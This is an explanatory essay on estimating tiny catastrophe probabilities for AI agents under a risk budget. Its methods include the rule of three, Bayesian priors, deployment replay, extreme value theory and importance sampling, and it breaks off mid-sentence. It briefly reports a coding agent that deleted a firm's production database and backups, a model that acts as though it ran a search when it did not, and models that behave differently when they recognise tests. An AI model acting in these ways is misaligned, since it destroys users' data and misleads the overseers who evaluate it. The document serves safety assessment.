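# Estimating very small catastrophe probabilities for AI agents that must stay within a risk limit

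## Risk budgets and the probabilities they rest on

A risk limit lets an AI agent act only while the probability of a specified disaster stays below a set number. An agent here is an AI system that can use tools to run code, change files, call other software and send messages, often without anyone approving each step. People can undo most of what agents do, and the limit is meant for the actions they can't undo. Aircraft engineers have used limits of this kind since the 1960s, and robotics researchers write them into planning software. Estimating the probability is harder than setting the limit, because disasters rare enough to tolerate usually happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them.

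A company might use an agent to maintain its customer databases. Over a year, the agent takes 10,000 irreversible actions, such as dropping old tables, purging expired backups and overwriting records during a migration. The catastrophe the company wants to prevent is permanent loss of customer records, meaning no usable copy survives anywhere. It will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of this per year.

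Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar case. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with one call to the firm's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the backups were lost because they were on the same storage volume as the data, and that the most recent restore point was months old. Reports differ on how much data PocketOS later recovered, which is a good reason to define "permanent" before an incident.

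Ten thousand irreversible actions a year is a plausible workload. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 irreversible actions would occur in 1.25 million tool calls a year, or about 3,400 a day. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and a database agent may well have a higher share of irreversible ones.

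### Limiting a probability

The company's rule is a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of a stated bad event be at most a given number. In symbols:

P(catastrophe) ≤ ε

Here ε is 0.001 and the period is one year. The company could instead ban an action outright, which requires no probability estimate and is probably the better choice where the company can do without the action. A ban on the outcome is much harder to meet. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the total safety cost must stay under a threshold with probability exactly 1. But *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) points out that zero risk is often impossible to guarantee, because some disturbance large enough to cause failure nearly always has a nonzero probability. Its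 example is a small aircraft steering around a storm. The same is true of the database agent, because a storage fault can always strike just after a deletion has removed the second-to-last copy. An agent with a risk limit of zero could therefore never delete anything.

The other alternative is to put a price on the catastrophe and let the agent weigh it against the benefits. Suppose the company sets the price at $10 million and a certain deletion saves $500. The agent goes ahead whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 500 ÷ 10,000,000, or 5 in 100,000. The yearly budget, spread evenly over 10,000 actions, allows only 1 in 10 million for each, so the agent could accept a risk almost 500 times too large. A price of $5 billion would fix this for deletions that save $500, but it would still be too low for deletions that save $5,000. Ono and colleagues point out that, in general, a large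 penalty cannot guarantee any bound on the probability.

A cap on expected cost looks closer to a chance constraint, but an agent can meet the cap and still break the constraint. Such caps are common in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error under safety limits. Say the company has a million customer records and caps the expected loss at 1,000 records a year. An agent that loses exactly 1,000 records every year meets the cap, and so does one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing all million. The first breaks the chance constraint every year, while the second just satisfies it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a well-chosen cost can make such a cap imply the limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

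The same example shows that a chance constraint allows an arbitrarily large violation if it is improbable enough, a point Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) make in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. To treat losing every customer's records as worse than losing one customer's, a company needs two constraints, each with its own ε.

### Dividing the budget

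A yearly limit does not settle whether the agent may run the next deletion. For that, the company can treat ε as a risk budget, a total probability of catastrophe to divide among the year's actions. What makes the division legitimate is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. If Aᵢ is the event that action i causes a catastrophe, then

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

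To see why, imagine a huge number of possible years, and mark a year once for every action in it that causes a catastrophe. The left side is the share of years with at least one mark, and the right side is the number of marks divided by the number of years. A year with three marks counts once on the left and three times on the right, so the right side is never smaller. This holds whether the marks fall independently or in clumps.

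With an equal split, each of the 10,000 actions gets 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million, and the allowances add up to 10⁻³.

Dependence between actions affects only how much of the budget is wasted. If the actions fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁷, the yearly risk is 0.0009995, which uses almost the whole budget. If a single hidden fault makes either all the actions destructive or none of them, the yearly risk is just 10⁻⁷, and the equal split is 10,000 times stricter than necessary. Ono and colleagues judge that most practical problems are closer to the first case. But they were considering obstacles on a flight path, and 10,000 deletions that all rely on one backup system may waste more of the budget.

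The agent's actions need not get equal shares of the risk budget. Ono and colleagues compare this to a racing driver who stays well away from the wall on the straights, where driving close to it gains nothing, and goes near it at the corners. If 9,900 of the agent's actions are routine purges that can meet a limit of 10⁻⁸, the other 100 can each have a limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, about 90 times the equal share.

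When several agents share a risk budget, someone has to track how much they have used in total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, working for a firm that would tolerate $250,000 of total exposure. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but together the orders exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Their budget is measured in money, but a budget measured in probability needs the same tracking.

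When an agent chooses each action based on what came before, the allowances must meet a further condition. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves that the total still holds for language-model agents that create sub-agents as they go, without assuming independence. However, each allowance must be a valid bound given everything known when the action is approved, including the information that led the agent to choose it.

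Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for civil aviation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with loss of the airplane, must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. That number goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They then assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and split the total equally, which gave each one 10⁻⁹. The database agent's allowance for one irreversible action is 10⁻⁷, the same as Concorde's allowance for all catastrophic system failures in an hour of flight.

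The FAA does not rely on the calculated probability alone. It generally requires that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. PocketOS would not have met the single-failure requirement, because one call was enough to cause the catastrophe.

### Three probabilities and two errors

The probability in the constraint is the true one, the share of years that would end in catastrophe if the same year could be repeated over and over in the real world. Nobody can observe it, so the assessor uses a nominal model, a single probability distribution that represents the best guess about how the agent, the database and the backups behave. The nominal model implies its own probability of catastrophe, but nobody can calculate this exactly for a complicated system. The assessor therefore estimates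 it by running the model many times on a computer.

Write p for the true probability, p₀ for the one the nominal model implies, and p̂ for the estimate. Then

p̂ − p = (p̂ − p₀) + (p₀ − p)

Sampling error, p̂ − p₀, is the difference between the estimate and the model's probability, and it comes from running a finite number of simulations. Model error, p₀ − p, is the difference between the model's probability and the true probability.

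A hypothetical example shows that running more simulations reduces sampling error but not model error. Suppose the model implies a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per action, which is within the limit. A billion simulated actions produce 53 catastrophes, so the estimate is 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, with a standard error of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred times as many runs would cut the standard error to a tenth. Now suppose the model omits a way for test credentials to reach live data, and the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The extra runs still bring the estimate closer to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 40 times too low, and nothing in the simulation output reveals the error. The real yearly risk is about 2%, twenty times the budget.

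Simulation specialists make the same distinction. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, note that more computation reduces simulation error, while reducing the error in a model's inputs takes more real-world data. According to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019), if the assessor has chosen a family of distributions that cannot represent the real system, an error remains however much data is collected.

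PocketOS is a fair example. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, and used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but in practice had very broad permissions. A model that assumes staging is isolated from production would put the probability of losing production data near zero, and running it a billion times would not correct that estimate.

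Planning methods with proofs of safety face this problem too. Hota and colleagues note that solving a chance-constrained problem requires the probability distribution, which is often unavailable in practice. They therefore require the constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, the set of distributions regarded as possible.

### Randomness, ignorance and calibration

A probability of 10⁻⁷ can describe two quite different situations. At company A, the only risk in a deletion is that a disk fails by chance during the few seconds when only one copy exists. At company B, deletions are harmless if the backups are sound, but if the backups are broken, each deletion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the last copy. The staff at B think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backups are broken, so B's risk per deletion is also 10⁻⁷.

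Company A can lower its risk only by changing the system, whereas one thorough test of Company B's backups would show whether its risk for the year is zero or about 63%. It would be odd to start 10,000 deletions without running that test. B's risk comes mostly from not knowing whether the backups work, and this kind of uncertainty affects all the actions at once.

*Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) similarly distinguishes a system's inherent randomness from the uncertainty of estimating its parameters with limited data. Some planners keep a separate number for each. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, by Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), the user sets a required probability that a robot avoids obstacles, which covers the random disturbances, and a confidence level for that guarantee, which covers the chance that the recorded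 data were misleading. For a single decision, the assessor may have to combine the two into one probability, but it still helps to know which part of the uncertainty a cheap test could remove.

People usually judge stated probabilities by their calibration, which is how closely they match the frequencies at which the events occur. Of the actions that an assessor gives a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, about 1 in 100 should cause one. At 10⁻⁷, nobody can check this by counting, because the database agent would take a thousand years to reach one expected catastrophe.

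Calibration across the actions an agent considers also doesn't guarantee accurate ratings for the actions it takes. Wang gives a counterexample, adapted here to the database agent's numbers. Half of the actions the agent considers are harmless and half carry a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷. A monitor rates every one of them at 10⁻⁷, which is correct on average, so the monitor is calibrated. If the agent carries out only actions from the risky half, perhaps because the difficult jobs are the ones that call for irreversible steps, the risk per action is double the monitor's rating and the total risk for the year is 2 in 1,000.

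### The order of work

To estimate a probability that can be compared with 10⁻⁷, an assessor must first define the event, including what counts as permanent and whose records count. The assessor then counts how many comparable actions the agent has already taken and how many went wrong. That record will nearly always be too short, so the assessor turns to simulation, including techniques such as importance sampling, which make the rare event common in the simulator and then correct the estimate for that change. This controls only sampling error, so the assessor must allow for model error separately. For critical assumptions that nobody can validate, the FAA advises building extra conservatism into the analysis or the design. Somebody, preferably not the agent whose actions are in question, then checks the estimate. If the checked figure is above the allowance, or too uncertain to compare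 with it, the agent does not take the action or hands it to a person.

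## What test records show, and how far they can be extrapolated

Suppose the database agent has carried out a million irreversible actions in testing without losing a customer record. That is a hundred years of its normal work, but supporting a limit of 10⁻⁷ per action would take thirty times as many actions without a loss. The assessor can test for longer, rely on what people already know about similar agents, or extrapolate from runs that came close to failure.

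### What to settle before counting

The assessor has to define a failure before a count of failures is useful. A test environment has no real customers, so the test needs an automatic check that a usable copy of every record survives. If the check covers only the live database, it will wrongly report a catastrophe when the agent drops a table that is still in the backups. If it confirms that a backup file exists without restoring from it, it will miss a corrupt file.

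The assessor must also choose a unit of exposure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. The database agent's dangerous moments may also cluster, in migrations. If its 10,000 yearly actions belong to 500 migration jobs, the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁶ per job. Changing the unit doesn't lengthen the record, though. A million actions make 50,000 jobs, which is still a hundred years of work.

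Finally, the test situations have to resemble the live ones. The same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A million test actions on tidy databases with working backups are weak evidence about the risk to a customer whose backups have stopped running.

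Published results often don't make clear how many independent trials they represent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. The tests in Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as the number of independent trials, and a "0%" reported without a denominator can't be used to calculate a bound on the true rate.

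### The rule of three

If each action causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the resulting bound, 3/n, the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence, and for 99% it would be 4.6. The bound means that if p were above 3/n, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

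A million clean actions therefore give the database agent an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, thirty times its limit. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ would take 3 × 10⁷ clean actions, or 3,000 years of work. If one catastrophe occurred, the number of actions needed would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁷. A clean first year in live use is almost no evidence that the agent is within its limit, because the bound is then 3 × 10⁻⁴ per action, which would allow an average of three catastrophes in the following year.

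The rule is practical for more common failures. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that records how often agents do damage through different network interfaces, uses it to set the number of runs. Showing that damage occurs less than 1% of the time takes a few hundred runs per setting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar calculation for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for something harmful. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers with the usual 95% confidence takes 299 prompts, none of which gets a harmful answer, so AdvBench is large enough.

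Kaur also measures the strength of the evidence from a clean result by comparing how likely that result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the company thinks the database agent's risk is either 10⁻⁷ or twice that, with equal probability. A million clean actions would lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 47.5%, while a single catastrophe in the million would raise it to 64%. When failures are more common, a clean result can be the stronger evidence. For example, if the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful answer. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that the higher rate is correct.

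All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the million test actions ran against one backup system, they tested only once whether backups work. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for agents on multi-step tasks and warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that test results carry over to deployment.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

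A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for *p*, called a prior, and updates it on the test record. The beta distribution is a convenient choice. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* clean trials, the average value of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), which is also the probability that the next action causes a catastrophe.

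One assessor claims to know nothing and uses Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another uses Beta(1, 10⁷), as if she had already seen one catastrophe in ten million similar actions. They interpret the same test record as follows.

| Clean test actions | Rule-of-three bound | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(1, 10⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
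| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

After a million clean actions, the two estimates differ by a factor of eleven and fall on opposite sides of the limit. The second assessor's estimate was 10⁻⁷ before the test, and the million clean actions lowered it by only 9%. The two estimates become close only after 30 million clean actions.

The first assessor's prior isn't neutral either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, observe that priors like this one put half their weight on values of p above 0.5. Nobody believes there is a 50% chance that the agent destroys customer records more often than not. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also a standard way to represent ignorance, yet it would halve the first assessor's estimate after a million clean actions. Winkler and colleagues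 recommend building the prior from real knowledge. In their medical example, 167 patients receive a new contrast dye and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior based on the old dye's known risk of 0.15% gives one of 0.11%.

They also advise against using a cautious upper bound in further calculations, because the errors can add up. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. If the database agent has performed ten kinds of action 100,000 times each without a catastrophe, the bound for each kind is 3 × 10⁻⁵. The average of those bounds is ten times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ bound from pooling all one million actions.

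In the classic statement of the problem, Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and an assessor with almost no prior information. For that assessor, the probability that the program survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. If we count actions instead of hours, the database agent with a million clean actions has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its next 10,000, which is ten times the yearly budget.

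They then asked what prior would let 1,000 hours of failure-free testing establish an even chance that a program runs for a million hours. Under one such prior, the assessor believes before testing that the program has a 46% chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs strong evidence of its own.

The developer's reputation is not enough evidence that a system is safe. If a development method has produced a safe system eight times out of eight, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that the ninth is safe is 9/10. Updates also make earlier test records less informative, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. An agent whose underlying model changes every few months may never build up a long record on one version.

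Computers have since become much cheaper, and an agent might complete 30 million simulated actions in a reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this, but reply that the test software and the check that determines whether a run has passed then become the sources of doubt. For the database agent, the main worry would be whether simulated backups fail the way real ones do. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

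### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI has tried to make its test situations match live ones by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing the results of a tool or helping with violence. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of the live rate. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

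The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

The median forecast error across categories for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI's June 2026 summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, reports the same median for all the releases together. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The nine largest errors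 among the 20 categories were all underestimates, which are dangerous because they could lead an agent to exceed its risk limit.

The results did not support the main registered hypothesis, which was that the forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better where behavior had changed, giving the closer estimate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

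Most of the large errors were model error, caused by differences between the simulated and live environments. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replayed conversations have a clear advantage over conventional tests because models rarely identify them as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it classified about 5% of both real and replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A model may behave differently when it identifies a test, so a clean record on conventional tests may not carry over to live use.

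The method cannot measure rates as low as the database agent's limit. For new kinds of misbehavior, the researchers put the detection threshold at 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. At the threshold rate, 700,000 replies contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 1 in 200. OpenAI says more generally that the approach can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is still fifty times the database agent's limit. Williams and colleagues give, as an example of something they would probably miss, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. At that rate (10⁻⁷), a sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case.

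They also replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. Giving an untested agent access to live systems could cause the damage they wanted to forecast, so they had another language model simulate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. The replays were realistic enough that a model judging pairs of runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time. A company could test a database agent in a similar way, but 120,000 sessions without a catastrophe would still leave a rule-of-three upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of catastrophe per session.

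### Extrapolating from near misses

Some runs without a catastrophe come closer to one than others, and a simple count of failures does not reflect this. Suppose that after every run, the testers measure how long it takes to restore all the customer records the agent deleted by mistake. Most runs need no restoration. The storage provider purges deleted data after 72 hours, so anything not restored by then is permanently lost. No test run has come near 72 hours, but 1% have taken more than 12 hours.

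Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. A related result covers the values above a high threshold u, which approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

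P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the probability falls just beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ controls how it falls further out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each extra hour cuts the probability by the same proportion. When ξ is negative, the values have a maximum. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very large values are much more common than when ξ is zero.

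In the example, the warning level u is 12 hours. If σ is 6 hours, permanent loss is at 72 hours, ten scale units (10σ) above u. The probability of a catastrophe per run is the formula's value multiplied by 1%, the share of runs that pass the warning level. The last column assumes one irreversible action per run.

| Shape ξ | Probability of catastrophe | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
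| −0.1 | 0 | within it |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 times |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 98 times |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 410 times |

These four curves look very similar in the range where there are data. With 10,000 test runs, about 100 pass the warning level, so the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1. A shape estimate of 0.05 would be compatible with every row of the table, and the risks in those rows range from zero to hundreds of times the limit.

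A million runs would help a good deal. If the true shape parameter is zero, fitting the curve to the 10,000 or so runs beyond the warning level would give a 95% range of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from a million runs without a catastrophe, but no lower bound. The fitted range is valid only if the curve keeps the same form out to 72 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that there are any grounds for such an assumption about software. An engineer can load a beam more and more heavily and watch it bend, but software tends to fail because of a particular combination of events, without a steady rise in stress beforehand. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, a single call removed the data together with the backups. Restore times in earlier runs would have given no warning, because the backups would have worked normally until they were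 deleted.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

For language models, a more natural measure of closeness to failure is the probability that a query gets a harmful answer. A model samples its output at random, so even a query it refuses every time in testing may have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast behavior in deployments much larger than the test.

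Their Gumbel-tail method starts with a sample of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use. The researchers find each query's elicitation probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output or by sampling many answers. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. They fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in use. They then convert that score back into a probability by reversing the formula.

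A simplified example fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. About 1 query in 100 reaches the first value, and about 1 in 1,000 reaches the second. This tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, and a straight line on this scale means that every further tenfold increase does the same. The 1-in-10,000 query should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%. A deployment of 100,000 queries should include one with a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

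Fitting a straight line means assuming that the scores have a shape parameter ξ of zero. Jones and colleagues support this partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a language model's prediction error to the amount of training. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove it, and most of the support for it comes from how well it forecasts.

A test of this forecasting method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query in the deployment, the one with the highest elicitation probability, were that close. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts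 must have missed by far more. The method, which fits only the ten highest queries, underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

The company would care more about aggregate risk, the researchers' term for the probability of at least one bad output when every query gets a single answer. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. With an error of that size, the true risk could easily be above 10⁻⁷ when the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The researchers could only check forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the method to work at larger scales but have not been able to verify it.

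Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where extrapolation does badly. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested.

They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail follows a straight line. The forecast tends to be too high if the true tail is lighter than exponential, for example because scores have an upper limit, and too low if it is heavier, as with a Pareto distribution. The second is that the test contains the kinds of queries that produce the worst results in use. If one kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the others, and the forecast can be far too low. For example, if 1 in 5,000 customers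 has backups on the same storage volume as the live data, a test on 1,000 customers' databases would probably include none of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. This training requires access to the model's training process, which a company that rents its agent usually lacks.

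Other researchers have worked on the inputs to these forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate each query's probability with importance sampling instead of running more trials, then apply extreme value theory to untested queries. But they forecast only slightly beyond their data, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%. Wu and Hilton have tried extrapolating from a model's internal activations.

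### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a version of the same model with weaker safety training, in which the rare behavior is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version to estimate how often the safer one fails. Their models are Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy modified to remove the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

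At each step of writing an answer, a language model assigns every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, which determines how likely the model is to choose it. Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe copy

At α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the unsafe copy. For a given harmful request, they start near the original and lower α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the mixture complies at least half the time. They then work back toward the original, sampling 13 to 100 answers per step, and stop when no answer complies. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

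The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line as α rises. Pernice and Aranguri observed this in their experiments for compliance rates below 50%, but warn that it may not hold in other settings. The further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope affects the estimate. If the measured rates run from 10% down to 1% and the line is extended to 10⁻⁷, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude using data that cover only one. A slope that is wrong by 10% would then change the answer by a factor of about three, and any bend in the line could change it far more.

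The reported reduction in sampling, up to 30-fold, comes from a test of ranking. The researchers took requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested how well each method could pick out those the model would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method beat importance sampling, and ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. But a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would rank the requests equally well, so the result doesn't show that an estimate of 10⁻⁷ is close to the truth. The method can still help decide what to test next, because it finds the riskier requests with fewer answers than direct sampling.

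For the database agent, a path between two models could help estimate how often the agent chooses to run a destructive command. Whether the backups then work depends on the storage system, so it can't be estimated by changing the agent's logits.

### Questions to ask of an extrapolated figure

The gap between the claimed probability and that of the rarest event in the data matters most, and a reader should ask for it in orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri could check their results against only 100,000 answers per request, so a claim of 10⁻⁷ based on either their method or the Gumbel-tail method goes well beyond the published tests.

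The assessor should also name the curve and show how the answer changes under other curves that fit the data about equally well. In the restore-time example, someone who sees only the row for ξ = 0 would think the agent was 4.5 times over its limit, when the data from 10,000 runs are consistent with both zero and 400 times. The assessor should report the whole range, and the company should not approve the agent just because one value in it is low enough.

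The assessor can check part of the method on existing data by fitting the curve to a random tenth of the runs, forecasting the worst result in the rest, and repeating this many times. Useful measures include how often the forecast was too low, the size of the worst error, and the average error. A good result supports extrapolation over one order of magnitude, but the next four remain untested.

No such check will reveal a cause that is missing from all the runs. The reader can look for such causes by asking whether the score would have risen before known incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion. If the score of an agent with an overly broad access token would have stayed low until the agent deleted everything, the extrapolated figure leaves out that kind of loss, and the company has to estimate it separately or remove the permission that makes it possible.

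## Importance sampling and splitting in a simulator

Assessors extrapolate because their records contain no catastrophes. With a simulator, an assessor can produce as many catastrophes as she likes by making conditions worse than normal, and then calculate how rare they would be under normal conditions.

Suppose the company builds a simulator of its storage system. For each irreversible action, the simulator combines disk wear, replication delay, load and other inputs into one stress variable X. Under the nominal model, X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated system permanently loses customer records when X exceeds 5.2, which has a probability p₀ of 9.96 × 10⁻⁸, just inside the limit of 10⁻⁷. Assessors can look up this probability in a table, so the example is a good test of the methods they need for simulators with thousands of random inputs, where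 no table exists.

### Drawing from the wrong distribution on purpose

Plain simulation draws n values of X from the nominal distribution and counts the share that end in catastrophe. The relative error (the standard error divided by p₀) is about 1/√(np₀). A relative error of 10% requires 100/p₀ runs, or about 10⁹ when p₀ is about 10⁻⁷. At one second per run, that is 32 years of computing.

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution in which catastrophes are common. Let f be the nominal density, g the proposal's density and A the set of values that cause a catastrophe. Then

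p₀ = ∫_A f(x) dx = ∫_A [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The second step only multiplies and divides by g, but it turns the probability into an average over draws from g. Each draw in A counts as its weight, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and every other draw counts as 0. The estimator is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of the runs that end in catastrophe)

It is correct on average as long as g is positive wherever a catastrophe is possible. Its relative error is

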